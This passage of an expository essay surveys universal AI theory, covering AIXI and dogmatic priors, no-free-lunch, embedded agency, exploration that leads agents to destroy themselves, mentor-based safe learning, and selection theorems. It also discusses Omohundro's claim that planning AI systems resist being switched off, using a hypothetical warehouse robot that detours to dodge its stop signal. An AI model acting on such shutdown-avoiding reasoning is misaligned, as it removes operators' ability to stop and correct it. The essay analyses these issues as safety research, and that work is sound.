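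In the coin game, suppose that only two environments are possible: the coins are either both fair or both two-headed. The description of fair coins is three bits shorter, which gives that environment eight times the weight. At first, a guess of one head wins with probability 8/9 × 1/2, or about 0.44, and a guess of two heads wins with probability 8/9 × 1/4 + 1/9, or about 0.33, so AIXI guesses one head. If both coins land heads, the weight of fair coins falls to a quarter of its earlier value, which is only twice the weight of two-headed coins. A guess of one head would now win with probability 1/3 and a guess of two heads with probability 1/2, so AIXI switches to guessing two heads. A single tail would rule out two-headed coins, and AIXI would guess one head from then on.

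According to *From AGI to ASI*, AIXI is optimal in the sense that no other agent has a higher expected reward on the weighted average across environments, although others may do better in particular environments. Legg and Hutter illustrate the difference with a game. A questioner lays out twenty $10 notes and asks "Yes or No?" about each, and the player gets the note by answering yes. By the thirteenth note, any intelligent player will be answering yes, but this time the questioner pulls out a gun and shoots the player. A player who hadn't noticed the pattern might have said no and lived. Legg and Hutter still call "yes" the more intelligent answer, because it was the better choice given what the player knew.

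### No free lunch

In the 1990s, David Wolpert and William Macready proved a theorem that people often cite against the idea of general intelligence. It concerns search. There is a finite set of points, and an unknown function gives each point one of finitely many values. A search method queries one point at a time, and may use the values it has seen to choose the next point. The no-free-lunch theorem says that, after any given number of queries, all search methods have the same average performance, provided that three conditions hold:

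- every possible function counts equally
- no method queries the same point twice
- performance depends only on the values found, and not, for example, on computing time

The smallest interesting case has three points, A, B and C, each with a value of 0 or 1, which gives eight possible functions. Each method makes two queries and scores the higher of the two values. The first always queries A and B. The second queries A, then B if it found a 1 or C if it found a 0.

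| Values at A, B, C | Best value from A and B | Best value from the method that adapts |
|---|---|---|
| 0, 0, 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0, 0, 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 0, 1, 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 0, 1, 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1, 0, 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1, 0, 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1, 1, 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1, 1, 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Average | 0.75 | 0.75 |

Every other method that doesn't repeat a query also averages 0.75. Whatever value the first query finds, half of the functions consistent with it have a 1 at any given remaining point, so the value doesn't help the method choose where to look next. The method fails only if it finds two zeros, which happens a quarter of the time. A method that queries A twice averages 0.5.

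The result depends on counting the functions equally. If the function with values 0, 1, 0 can't occur, the fixed method averages 5/7 over the other seven and the adaptive method averages 6/7. The adaptive method does better because a 0 at A now makes a 1 more likely at C than at B.

Some critics have argued that the theorem makes universal intelligence impossible. Legg and Hutter reply that it doesn't apply, because their measure doesn't count environments equally. They are right, and AIXI does outscore an agent that acts at random. But this reply makes the weighting responsible for AIXI's whole advantage. (Legg and Hutter also allow that some other theorem of this kind might limit computable agents, though they knew of none. If one did and humans exceeded the limit, they add, this would prove that something in humans is incomputable.)

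### How a bad prior can control AIXI

The weighting depends on the reference machine. If one machine needs a 100-bit program to imitate another, switching between them can lengthen an environment's shortest description by up to 100 bits and reduce its weight by a factor of up to 2^100. Legg and Hutter expected the difference to be small for reasonable machines.

The choice of machine does limited harm in pure prediction. An idealised predictor that weights hypotheses in this way makes a bounded number of mistakes on any computable sequence, and changing the machine changes the bound only by a constant. The predictor observes the right answer each time, whatever it guessed, but an agent observes only the consequences of what it did, so it may never discover that its beliefs about other actions are wrong.

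Leike and Hutter (2015) proved in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* that the choice of machine can make AIXI perform very badly. A prior is the set of weights an agent starts with. Hutter invented AIXI, so the proof was partly a criticism of his own theory.

For any computable policy, such as always standing still, Leike and Hutter construct an environment that behaves exactly like AIXI's original mixture of environments as long as the agent follows the policy. Once the agent deviates, the environment gives zero reward forever. They define a new prior that gives this environment, for example, 100 times the weight of the original mixture. Every computable environment still has some weight, so the new prior is a legitimate universal prior.

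While the agent stands still, the punishing world and the original mixture predict the same observations, so the punishing world stays 100 times as likely as the original mixture. Let the best possible future be worth 1 and the worst 0. If AIXI moves, it expects nothing from the punishing world and at most 1 from the original mixture, for a weighted average of at most 1/101, or just under 0.01. If it stands still, both worlds give the same expected reward. AIXI therefore stands still as long as it expects more than 0.01 from doing so. Leike and Hutter call this a "dogmatic prior", because fear of hell makes the agent conform to an arbitrary ideology.

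The damage can be severe even in easy tasks. Suppose the agent earns 1 for each binary digit it predicts correctly, and the dogma is a policy that gets only every third digit right. That policy earns 1/3 on average, which is above 0.01, so AIXI keeps following it and does worse than random guessing. AIXI could learn that the threat is empty only by disobeying, and it always calculates that the risk is too great. A version of AIXI that maximized only the next reward would avoid this problem, because most of the punishment comes later.

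A second construction makes AIXI indifferent between all policies when only rewards from the first m steps count. Its reference machine uses the first m bits of each program to scramble the agent's actions before the environment receives them. With one step and two actions, half the weight is on worlds that leave the action unchanged and half on worlds that swap it for the other, so the environment receives each action with probability one half, whichever one the agent chose. The same happens over m steps. No action therefore affects expected reward, and AIXI's behaviour depends entirely on how it breaks ties.

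These results also affect the intelligence measure Υ, because it depends on the choice of reference machine. An AIXI built with one reference machine can score close to the minimum on a Υ defined with another, and a policy of doing nothing scores close to the maximum on at least one version of Υ.

An obvious remedy is to allow only natural reference machines, but nobody has found a satisfactory definition of "natural". Leike and Hutter consider requiring that the chosen machine and some standard machine can imitate each other with short programs. In the standing-still example, the dogmatic machine needs only 7 extra bits to imitate the original one, but the original needs a program long enough to describe the dogma to imitate the dogmatic one. The requirement would therefore exclude complicated dogmas more easily than simple ones, and standing still is about as simple as a policy can be.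 The requirement also leaves open which machine should be the standard.

### Pareto optimality

Pareto optimality doesn't require a prior to weight the environments. A policy is Pareto optimal in a class of environments if no other policy does at least as well in all of them and better in at least one. Hutter proved in 2002 that AIXI is Pareto optimal, but Leike and Hutter later showed that every policy is Pareto optimal in the class of all computable environments.

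In the coin game, for example, suppose the class contains only two worlds, one with fair coins and one with coins that always land tails. A player who always guesses 0 heads wins every round in the second world but only a quarter of the rounds in the first. A rival guesses 0 until a head turns up and guesses 1 from then on. The rival also wins every round in the second world, and wins more often in the first, so always guessing 0 isn't Pareto optimal.

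In a third world, exactly one head turns up, in the first round. Both players lose that round. After that, the player who always guesses 0 wins every round, while the rival has switched to 1 and loses every round. The rival therefore no longer does at least as well as the other player in every world. A rival could switch back to 0 after a long run of tails, but that switch could lose rounds in yet another world.

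Leike and Hutter construct such a world for any rival policy. If a rival does better than a given policy somewhere, the two must act differently after some shared history. In the new world, the agent first receives the observations in that history. If it then takes the action that the given policy would take, it gets a reward of 1 in every later round, and otherwise it gets 0. Leike and Hutter call this a "buddy environment". It is computable even if the policy isn't, because a program needs to store only a finite history and one action. So for any policy, however bad, and any such rival, the class contains a world where the policy does better than the rival.

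The proof works only because the class is so large. Many of the buddy worlds are of no interest to anyone, yet under Pareto optimality one policy can't count as better than another if it does worse in even one of them. In a smaller class, such as the one with two kinds of coins, Pareto optimality can still rule policies out.

Some results for AIXI still hold. It has the highest expected reward under its own prior, though this is now a much weaker reason to favour it. It also learns to predict the rewards of the policy it is following, though not of policies it never tries. An agent of AIXI's kind approaches the best possible performance if it looks further and further ahead in worlds where the rules don't change and every state can be reached from every other. Another agent, BayesExp, adds extra exploration. On average it approaches the best performance still available to it in every computable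 environment, whatever the reference machine, but it has to take actions that it expects to be dangerous or to greatly reduce its reward. Leike and Hutter conclude that AIXI is a relative theory of intelligence, and leave open what a good general standard would be.

### Worlds that contain the agent

Even with a good prior, the class E leaves out every world that contains AIXI, because E includes only computable worlds and AIXI isn't computable. Demski and Garrabrant object in *Embedded Agency* that an agent that is part of its world needs to consider worlds that include itself, and AIXI can't. The same problem arises when one AIXI plays against another, because neither one's possible environments include the other.

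Scaled-down versions of the agent, which are computable like real agents, face a similar problem. An agent that simulates every program up to some running time takes longer to run than any one of those programs. A world that contains such an agent is therefore too slow to be among the programs the agent simulates.

Demski and Garrabrant's objection matters because the guarantees about AIXI's learning assume that the true environment has positive weight, a condition game theorists call a "grain of truth". *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Wyeth and Hutter, 2025) compares ordinary AIXI to a person playing a video game, who watches the screen and presses buttons but never thinks of himself as something the game is simulating. The paper then examines the most direct repair, "joint AIXI", which predicts its own actions and observations together as one sequence.

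This repair can fail in a trivially simple world, where the agent sends a 0 or a 1 and gets the same digit back as its reward. Wyeth and Hutter prove that for some sequence of actions, the probability joint AIXI's model gives to the correct rewards falls towards zero. Ordinary AIXI's model doesn't have this problem, because its list of possible worlds includes this one, so the probability it gives to the correct rewards never falls far below that world's initial weight.

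The failure may never occur in practice. No program could produce the sequence of actions that causes it, and joint AIXI might never choose that sequence. The model's probabilities can also add up to less than 1, and if they are rescaled to add up to exactly 1, the model does learn every deterministic environment. Wyeth and Hutter don't know whether joint AIXI would behave well in reasonable worlds.

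An older approach, from researchers at MIRI, enlarges the class instead. It lets the programs that describe environments consult an imaginary device called a "reflective oracle". The oracle answers questions of the form "Is the probability that this program outputs 1 greater than p?", even about programs that consult the oracle themselves. It answers at random in borderline cases, which prevents a contradiction when a program asks whether it is more likely than not to output 1 and then does the opposite. Such a program outputs 1 exactly half the time, so neither answer is wrong. An AIXI that uses such an oracle is no harder to compute than the environments in its class, so the class can include environments that contain it.

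*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) builds on this work. Its agents hold beliefs about whole universes that include the agent itself, and they predict their own actions as well as their observations. The main difficulty is circularity. Suppose two players each keep a list of policies that the other might follow, and each works out the best response. The first player's best response may not be on the second player's list. Adding it changes the second player's best response, which may then be missing from the first player's list. For both players to have a grain of truth, the lists must already contain the best responses that the players work out from them.

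Meulemans and colleagues prove that a solution exists. They define a new oracle that answers questions about a universal prediction model, which is an average over programs that can consult the oracle. The resulting class includes every computable universe, as well as universes that contain agents of this kind. The drawbacks compared with the older oracles are that all the agents must start with the same prior and each can plan only a limited number of steps ahead.

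Widening the class of environments also changes which actions count as good. In the twin prisoner's dilemma, two identical copies of an agent each choose whether to cooperate or defect. Each does better by defecting, whatever the other does, so under standard game theory both should defect. Yet both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. An agent whose model of the world includes itself can treat its own choice as evidence of what its copy will choose, and Meulemans and colleagues argue that it may then rationally cooperate. Philosophers still dispute whether agents should decide this way.

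None of these agents could run on a physical computer. They can include themselves among the possible worlds, but a real agent is also smaller than its world, and unlimited computing power avoids that problem instead of solving it. Wyeth and Hutter think highly of the reflective-oracle approach, but they call this its main limitation and say it leaves unclear how such an agent would treat self-improvement. They also describe a model by Laurent Orseau and Mark Ring in which the agent is only a collection of bits in the world's computation. This model seems to capture every difficulty of being part of a world, but they doubt it is a useful theory of intelligence because it assumes so little.

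### The dispute over general intelligence

In December 2025, Yann LeCun and Demis Hassabis argued in public about whether general intelligence exists. LeCun, then leaving Meta, said on a podcast that there is "no such thing as general intelligence", as The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence complete BS* reports. He argued that the term really means human-level intelligence, and that this only looks general to humans. Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, replied that LeCun was "just plain incorrect" and was confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence. He argued that brains are extremely general.

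In *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026), LeCun and colleagues proposed a replacement for the concept of AGI. According to The Decoder's *Yann LeCun wants to replace the AGI concept with superhuman adaptable intelligence*, they argue that a definition limited to human abilities is by definition not general, and that other definitions, including Hassabis's, are either impossible to measure or inconsistent.

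Much of this disagreement disappears once each side says which tasks it means. LeCun is right that no agent is good at everything, and the no-free-lunch theorem supports him if all possible problems count equally. But Hassabis's position doesn't require an agent to be good at everything. A person can be competent at a huge range of tasks that arise on Earth and still be hopeless at most of the arbitrary functions a mathematician could write down.

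François Chollet argues in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) that intelligence is always relative to a range of tasks. He defines it as how efficiently a system acquires new skills over that range, given its prior knowledge and the amount of experience it needs. This definition separates skill from the ability to learn. Legg and Hutter similarly point out that a program could earn a respectable score on an IQ test by using a separate algorithm for each kind of question, yet be almost useless for anything else.

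Other researchers have tried to build tests that don't depend on human tasks. In José Hernández-Orallo's C-Test, which Legg and Hutter describe, the test taker gives the next letter in sequences such as "a, d, g, j", where the answer is m. A formula calculates each question's difficulty from the length and running time of the shortest program that produces the pattern. The test uses only questions where one answer is much simpler than the alternatives, which makes the choice of reference machine matter less. Legg and Hutter's main criticism is that the test taker predicts but never acts. A high score would therefore be weak evidence of how well an agent avoids irreversible mistakes.

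One way to compare agents without choosing tasks or weights is to call one more general than another if it does at least as well in every environment and better in at least one. This could work for chess with altered rules, where Kasparov might match or beat an unmodified Deep Blue under every new set of rules. But Leike and Hutter proved that no policy is better than another in this sense across the class of all computable environments. Calling one agent more general than another therefore requires either leaving some environments out or deciding how much each one counts.

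## The safety cost of covering every environment

Some agents can meet a standard that covers every computable environment and needs no weights. It asks an agent to do as well as possible eventually, judged from wherever the agent stands by then. Lattimore and Hutter (2011), in *Asymptotically Optimal Agents*, called this asymptotic optimality. A policy π is strongly asymptotically optimal in a class M if, for every environment μ in M,

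V*(μ, h) − V(π, μ, h) → 0 as the history h gets longer.

V(π, μ, h) is now the agent's expected reward from history h onwards, with distant rewards counting for less and the total scaled to between 0 and 1. V*(μ, h) is the highest expected reward any policy could achieve from the same history. If the environment involves chance, the gap between the two must close with probability 1. The weak version requires only the average gap over time to close, so the agent may keep making serious mistakes forever if they become rare enough.

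This standard is much easier to meet than low regret because the comparison starts from the agent's own history. In the world of two doors with no exit, an agent that picks the wrong door loses 1 per step forever, but it counts as optimal from the next step on because no policy could do better from inside that room. Lattimore and Hutter point this out and think it is probably unavoidable in environments with traps. *Thompson Sampling is Asymptotically Optimal in General Environments* (2016) can only show that regret grows more slowly than time by assuming that an agent can switch to the best policy late and still recover most of the value.

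Lattimore and Hutter also proved that no deterministic policy meets the strong version in every computable environment, at least for ordinary ways of discounting future rewards. In *A Strongly Asymptotically Optimal Agent in General Environments*, Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2019) built an agent, Inq, that meets it by acting partly at random. Inq is more likely to explore when it expects to learn more. Its probability of exploring falls towards zero, but it never stops exploring.

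### Why exploration can never stop

An agent has two levers. The left one gives a reward of ½ every time, and the right one gives no reward. After pulling the right lever 20 times, the agent never pulls it again.

A second world could be identical until the 21st pull of the right lever, after which every reward is 1. The agent has the same experience in both worlds, so it never makes that pull, and it earns ½ forever when it could have earned 1. The second world is computable, so the agent isn't asymptotically optimal in every computable environment. The same argument works if the agent gives up on the right lever only after a million pulls.

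Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020), in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, turned this argument into a theorem about danger. They assume that, in the true environment, the agent's prospects never approach the maximum of 1 (the "No Heaven Assumption"). An agent already doing almost perfectly would have nothing to gain from exploring.

The first result is the Try Everything Lemma. With probability 1, a strongly asymptotically optimal agent carries out any given computable plan of finite length infinitely often from any situation that a program could recognise and that keeps coming up. An agent that stopped after n tries would miss out in an environment where the next try brings maximal rewards forever.

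To finish the proof, suppose some plan, started from a recurring situation, would bring about an event E with probability at least ε. The agent carries out the plan infinitely many times without overlap. The chance that E still hasn't happened after n attempts is at most (1 − ε)ⁿ. If ε is 1%, this is 37% after 100 attempts and about 0.004% after 1,000. So for every event E, with probability 1, either E happens or it stops being accessible, meaning that no recurring situation remains from which such a plan could start.

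The title comes from letting E be the agent's destruction. Cohen and colleagues deliberately leave "destroyed" undefined, because the theorem holds for every event and so for any definition of destruction. "Destroyed" could mean that all future rewards are 0, that the agent's actions no longer affect what it observes, or even that a particular person, shown the history, would be more than 90% likely to say that the agent seemed destroyed. They formally define "incapacitated" to mean that destruction has become inaccessible. They reason that an advanced agent in the real world must have lost a great deal of capacity if it can no longer cause its own destruction.

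This stretches the word "incapacitated". If someone fences off the only cliff, the agent is formally incapacitated, though it may be better off. But E doesn't have to be something that happens to the agent. The theorem applies equally if E is a robot crushing a colleague.

This is a characterisation result because it covers every strongly asymptotically optimal agent, whatever its internal design. Cohen and colleagues prove a slightly weaker version for weakly optimal agents, in which the situation must come up in a positive fraction of all steps. Learning from near misses doesn't help either, because the agent must keep trying plans that it has strong reason to think are deadly. One of the researchers wondered as a child whether jumping from high enough would let him fly, but he never tested it and so never found out.

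AIXI is not asymptotically optimal, since it may decide that exploring isn't worth the risk. Cohen and colleagues give an example with a simpler Bayesian agent. A safe action always pays ½, while a risky one either pays 0 until some unknown step and 1 from then on, or never pays. At the start, trying the risky action once, then sticking with it if it paid and switching to the safe action if it didn't, is worth 0.5875, so the agent should explore. If the risky action still pays nothing at step 100, another try is worth at most 0.455, so the agent should stop. It may miss higher rewards, but stopping seems sensible.

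Researchers are still designing agents to this standard. *A Model-Free Universal AI* (Kim and Lee, 2026) presents an agent that needs no explicit model of its environment and eventually gets within ε of the best possible performance, provided the true environment is among those it considers. The argument about levers seems to apply to this agent too, if the invented worlds are among the environments it considers and its prospects stay more than ε below the maximum.

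### How fast the risk adds up

The theorem is about the limit, and says nothing about how soon the agent comes to grief. Suppose that every exploration has a 1% chance of ending in a trap. If the agent explores at step t with probability 1/t, its chance of surviving T steps is

(1 − 0.01/1) × (1 − 0.01/2) × … × (1 − 0.01/T) ≈ 0.994 × T^(−0.01).

With probability 1/t², each 0.01/t becomes 0.01/t², and the infinite product is sin(0.1π)/(0.1π), or about 0.984.

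| Steps | Survival, exploring with probability 1/t | Survival, exploring with probability 1/t² |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 95% | 98.4% |
| 1 million | 87% | 98.4% |
| 1 billion | 81% | 98.4% |
| no limit | 0% | 98.4% |

With 1/t, survival falls below one half only after about 7 × 10²⁹ steps. At a billion steps per second, this would take more than a thousand times the age of the universe. The designer of a robot with a service life of ten years might reasonably ignore the result. But how fast survival falls depends heavily on the danger of each exploration. If that danger were 20% instead of 1%, only about 5% of agents would survive a million steps.

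The 1/t² schedule is safer because exploration effectively ends. The agent explores about 1.6 times on average over its infinite life, and the chance that it never explores again after step 100 is 100/101, or about 99%. Suppose the right lever starts paying 1 at step 1,000. The agent has a 99.9% chance of never discovering this, so it is not asymptotically optimal. If it survived, an agent using 1/t would have an even chance of trying the lever by about step 2,000.

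Even exploring with probability 1/t at step t is not enough for every computable environment. If a valuable option is available only at steps 2, 4, 8, 16 and so on, the agent's expected number of tries is ½ + ¼ + ⅛ + … = 1. Inq therefore bases its exploration on what it expects to learn instead of on a fixed schedule.

### Asking a mentor

Much of reinforcement learning avoids the problem by assuming that an agent can get from every state to every other, so that no mistake is permanent. Cohen and colleagues object that an algorithm built on this assumption may fail catastrophically where the assumption is false. They suggest that artificial agents may need something like parenting, since parents try to arrange a child's surroundings so that exploring might lead to a broken arm but not a broken neck.

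Three proposals give the agent a mentor, possibly a human, who can choose actions for it. One is Mentee, from the same paper by Cohen and colleagues. The others are in Kosoy's *Delegative Reinforcement Learning* (2019) and Cohen and Hutter's *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (2020).

| Agent | Environments covered | Guarantee | What the mentor must be like |
|---|---|---|---|
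| Mentee | every computable environment | It eventually does at least as well as the mentor would from the same position, and its chance of deferring falls to zero. | The mentor's policy is among those the agent considers possible. The mentor needn't be good at the task, but the exploration is only as safe as the mentor. |
| Kosoy's agent | a finite list of environments, each with finitely many states | Regret, measured from the start, grows more slowly than the planning horizon, and so does the number of delegations. | The mentor never enters a trap, and in every state has more than some fixed probability of taking a best long-term action. |
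| Cohen and Hutter's pessimistic agent | any countable class for performance; for safety, a class defined by limits on computing time and memory | It eventually matches the mentor and stops asking. With high probability it never causes a given kind of unprecedented event. | The mentor's policy is among those the agent considers possible. To rule out a catastrophe altogether, people must also trust the mentor not to cause it. |

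Mentee explores only by deferring to its mentor, and is more likely to defer when it expects to learn more about the world or the mentor. Its initial uncertainty is finite, so it has only a finite amount to learn, and its rate of deferral falls toward zero. Cohen and colleagues tested it on a ten-by-ten grid where each cell had a 20% chance of holding a trap that gave a reward of −30 forever. The mentor knew where the traps were and otherwise moved at random. Over 20 runs, Mentee did better on average than the mentor and three asymptotically optimal agents, and deferred in about 7% of steps.

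But Mentee is safe only in how it explores. The paper that introduces Mentee states that the agent could still destroy itself while pursuing reward, if it generalises badly from what it has seen. The performance guarantee would still hold if this happened, because it compares Mentee with a mentor in the same position, and the mentor couldn't get out of a trap either.

Kosoy's guarantee is stronger because it counts regret from the beginning. The agent keeps a list of hypotheses about the environment and the mentor, and drops those that become too improbable. It takes an action itself only if, under every remaining hypothesis, the mentor would sometimes take that action in the same state. Otherwise it delegates to the mentor. If the planning horizon becomes 16 times longer, the bound on regret becomes 8 times larger and the number of delegations roughly doubles. The drawback is that the guarantee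 covers only a short list of environments. All else being equal, a hundred times as many hypotheses makes the bound on regret more than a thousand times larger.

The pessimistic agent considers only its most probable models of the world, just enough to cover a fraction β of its belief. It then chooses the policy whose expected reward is highest in the worst of these models. It asks the mentor for help if the mentor seems likely to do much better, or if every policy has a worst-case expected reward of zero.

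The agent's safety comes from a model that is identical to the real world until some event E happens, after which all rewards are 0. As long as E has never happened, every observation fits this model as well as it fits the real world. If β is high enough, the model stays among those the agent considers, so the worst case for causing E is zero reward. Leike and Hutter used a similar punishing world to make AIXI follow an arbitrary dogma, but here it keeps the agent from doing things that nobody has done before. The designers don't need to know what E is or how to describe it.

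The probability that the agent ever causes E before it has happened is at most (1 − β)/w, where w is the twin's initial weight. If w is one in 100,000, β must be above 0.9999999 to bring this bound below 1%, and at β = 0.95 the bound guarantees nothing. Cohen and Hutter suggest letting the mentor act alone for a while first, which could make the weights much larger. The proof also requires that the real world never gives a reward of zero, and the agent is practical to run only with very simple models. The bound also applies to good events that have never happened, so an agent pessimistic enough to be safe may never be the first to do something useful.

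### The agent that does nothing

All these guarantees combine safety with some level of performance. Even if the agent didn't have to achieve anything, safety might not hold in every environment. A robot that never moves, for example, does harm by standing still if it is parked in front of the only fire exit when the alarm sounds.

One can define a world like this for any policy. Lattimore and Hutter prove that no computable policy is even weakly asymptotically optimal for all deterministic computable environments. Their proof uses an environment that gives a reward of 1 whenever the agent departs from a given policy and 0 otherwise. If the policy is to do nothing, this environment rewards any movement.

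Randomness doesn't protect the agent. If it always has two actions, then after any history its policy gives at least one of them a probability of one half or more. If the hostile world does harm whenever the agent takes that action during the first ten steps, the agent's chance of getting through them unharmed is at most (½)¹⁰, or less than 0.1%. Like Leike and Hutter's buddy environments, this world is computable even if the policy isn't. Staying safe there is also easy, because the other action never causes harm.

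So each of these worlds has a safe policy, but no single policy is safe in all of them. The exception is when "safe" describes only what the agent does, as with the warehouse robot's stop rule, which a motionless robot can never break. But if people care about the consequences, they have to rule out some environments or give the agent another source of information.

A mentor is such a source, but Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, show that a mentor isn't always enough. They multiply the chances of avoiding catastrophe at each step, which is a much harsher standard than adding up rewards. An agent that makes 1,000 mistakes in a million steps has an error rate of only 0.1%, but if each mistake has a 1% chance of being fatal, its chance of surviving them all is about 0.004%. Plaut and colleagues assume that advice for one situation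 is nearly as good in similar ones. Even so, an algorithm that asks for help in a shrinking fraction of steps will, in some cases, almost certainly cause a catastrophe that the mentor would have avoided. Their algorithm succeeds when the mentor's policy comes from a class that is simple enough to learn.

*Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) extends this to earning rewards in worlds with traps and infinitely many states. The agent's average regret and its rate of asking for help both go to zero. Unlike the guarantees for Mentee and the pessimistic agent, this guarantee compares the agent with a mentor who started in the same place and may have avoided the trap. But learning can be extremely slow. The bound on total regret grows as T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)), where T is the number of steps and n is the number of dimensions needed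 to describe a situation. Halving the bound on average regret therefore takes 16 times as many steps with one dimension and about 4 million times as many with ten.

*Learning When Not to Learn* (2025) replaces the mentor with an option to abstain. Its algorithm achieves regret that grows more slowly than time when the inputs come from a fixed distribution, and the paper proves two impossibility results about the limits of caution. Abstaining only helps where it is harmless, and the robot in front of the fire exit would do harm by abstaining.

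Caution also reduces an agent's reward in worlds that turn out to be safe. *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (2026) measured this effect with two levers, one giving a reward 70% of the time and the other 30%, in a world that might contain a trap. The infra-Bayesian agent does not assign a probability to the trap being there and prepares for the worse case. When only 1% of the worlds were risky, its regret was substantially higher than that of ordinary Bayesian agents.

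## Claims about every agent design

The proofs about Mentee, Kosoy's agent and the pessimistic agent are existence results, while the theorem about the dangers of exploring is a characterisation result. Wentworth drew this distinction in 2019 in *Theory of Ideal Agents, or of Existing Agents?* and pointed out that the two kinds of result call for different trade-offs. Someone building an agent wants the strongest properties possible, even if many other designs lack them. Someone describing agents wants to cover as many of them as possible, and can accept weak properties as long as real agents have them. Wentworth wanted to describe organisms, neural networks and markets, and he suspected that many of his disagreements with Demski came from this difference in purpose.

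Wentworth's example of a result for builders is logical induction, which treats the probability of an unproved mathematical statement as a price. Its inventors constructed an algorithm that sets these prices so that no trader with an efficient strategy can make unlimited profits while risking a limited amount. Wentworth calls this a major advance in design, because the algorithm's beliefs eventually become sensible even though its resources are finite. It is much less useful for describing existing agents, since bacteria and cats probably don't have logical inductors inside them. But the inventors also proved that every pricing method that traders can't exploit in this way has many other good properties. Wentworth later noted, in *Some Existing Selection Theorems*, that logical induction can also be read as a result about which agents will arise.

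### The space of possible minds

Eliezer Yudkowsky warns against generalising about all minds in *The Design Space of Minds-in-General* (2008). Humans share one brain architecture, but two AI designs might have less in common than a person and a petunia. If we consider only minds specifiable in a trillion bits or less, a claim about all of them has two to the trillionth power chances to be false, while a claim that at least one has some property has just as many chances to be true.

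The number of possible designs is a good reason to distrust a claim about all of them that generalises from a few examples, or from imagining oneself in the machine's place, but it isn't an objection to a proof. For example, every program of up to a trillion bits gives the same output when it runs twice from the same state on the same inputs, even though that claim has just as many chances to fail. Yudkowsky himself advises working out what a mind will do from how it is made.

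Arbital's *Mind design space is wide* gives a later version of the argument, with a billion yes-or-no design choices instead of a trillion bits. It allows for claims about what most designs do. It also offers builders hope that, if most minds seem to have some unwelcome property, an unusual design may lack it.

In *The Basic AI Drives* (2008), Steve Omohundro argues that sufficiently advanced AI systems "of any design" will have drives to improve themselves, protect their goals from modification, avoid being switched off and acquire resources. He says even a robot built to play chess would resist being turned off, because it can't win games while it is off.

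Two qualifications narrow the claim. Omohundro calls these tendencies drives because they will be present unless somebody explicitly counteracts them, so a design without them wouldn't refute him. He also uses "AI system" to mean one that has goals, looks ahead to the consequences of its actions, and takes the actions it believes are most likely to meet its goals. His argument depends almost entirely on that condition. A system that plans for a goal has a reason to avoid being switched off if it can foresee that this would prevent the goal, but a system that doesn't plan has no such reason.

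Narrowing "any" in this way is acceptable as long as people can check the condition without already knowing whether the conclusion holds. Yudkowsky has met people who protect their generalisations by declaring that whatever behaves differently isn't a mind.

### A lookup table that behaves like a planner

The warehouse robot that looks 14 steps ahead chooses the detour where the stop signal can't reach it. A table could replace its planner. Each row would list everything the robot has received so far and the action the planner would have taken. With 256 possible radio readings per step, a table for 14 steps would have about 5 × 10³³ rows. The robot would look up the right row, take the action, and drive behind the shelving exactly as before.

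The table has a drive to avoid being stopped if a drive is a pattern of behaviour, because its policy over those 14 steps is the same as the planner's. But if a drive has to follow from looking ahead for the sake of a goal, the table has none, because it doesn't look ahead or act for the sake of a goal. Omohundro's argument is about planning, so it applies to the table only indirectly, because the table copies a planner.

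The difference matters for safety because many safety measures change something inside the agent. Suppose an engineer lowers the planner's reward for a delivery from 50 to 14. The detour is then worth 14 − 14 = 0 and the corridor is worth ½ × 6 + ½ × (−4) = 1, so the planner goes back to the corridor, where the operator can stop it. The table has no reward to change, so the engineer would have to rewrite its rows.

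If a lookup table has the same policy as a planner, any claim that depends only on the policy is true of the table if it is true of the planner. Claims about an agent's internal workings need a further condition that excludes the table.

### Selection theorems and the agent structure problem

No one will ever build a table with 5 × 10³³ rows, so it may be more useful to ask which agents some process is likely to produce. In *Selection Theorems* (2021), Wentworth calls a result of this kind a selection theorem. Such a theorem describes the features that agents will have if a given environment favours them over others. The process needn't be biological. *Understanding Selection Theorems* gives the examples of a researcher who scraps some designs and keeps others, and a market in which traders thrive or go bankrupt.

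One such question is whether agent-like behaviour implies agent-like architecture. Garrabrant asked it in August 2019, and *Agent Structure Problem*, a forum's index of posts on the subject, lists contributions up to March 2026. In *Towards a formalization of the agent structure problem* (2024), Alex Altair tries to formalize the question. He provisionally defines agent structure as having three parts: a model of the world that improves with observation, a module that proposes actions and predicts their outcomes, and a representation of values used to pick the best outcome.

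Altair imagines running every policy in a class through every environment in another class, discarding those that perform badly, and asks how much agent structure the remaining policies must have. The environments have to be varied. If they were all mazes without loops, a policy of following the left wall would always reach the end, despite having no interesting structure. Lookup tables would also pass, since there is one for any policy that does well, so Altair suggests limiting the length of a policy's description. A table needs a row for every sequence of observations, so its length grows exponentially with time, while a planner's program stays the same length. But a limit that is too strict, such as ten lines of code, would exclude every policy that performs well.

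He hopes for a result that gives the least agent structure a machine-learning model could have, given its number of parameters, how long it ran and how well it did. He says this isn't yet a conjecture, because most of the terms, including "degree of agent structure", still lack definitions. He would find a disproof equally exciting. A proof would only be a description, but it would be useful because researchers who examine neural networks would know that there is a representation of values to find, though not where to look.

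*Robust Finite Policies are Nontrivially Structured*, from a research fellowship run by Dovetail, proves the much narrower result that, in the long run, a lookup table is no more robust than its default action. The table has finitely many rows and uses the default action for everything else. The paper considers a sequence of environments with more and more starting points and goals. A policy's performance is the sum of its chances of success over all of them, and its robustness is how fast this sum grows. For example, if a table handles 1,000 delivery tasks perfectly and its default action, "drive forward", succeeds at one in ten of the others, it scores 1,000 + 900 = 1,900 on 10,000 tasks. A policy with a 30% success rate everywhere scores 3,000, and its lead keeps growing as tasks are added.

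The proof then assumes that every policy runs on a finite automaton, a machine with a fixed number of internal states that reads its input one symbol at a time. If such a machine is more robust than every policy that always takes the same action, it can't be a lookup table, so at least two of its actions must each be the output for infinitely many inputs. A machine with finitely many states can only do this by looping through states, so it must contain at least two loops, one for each action.

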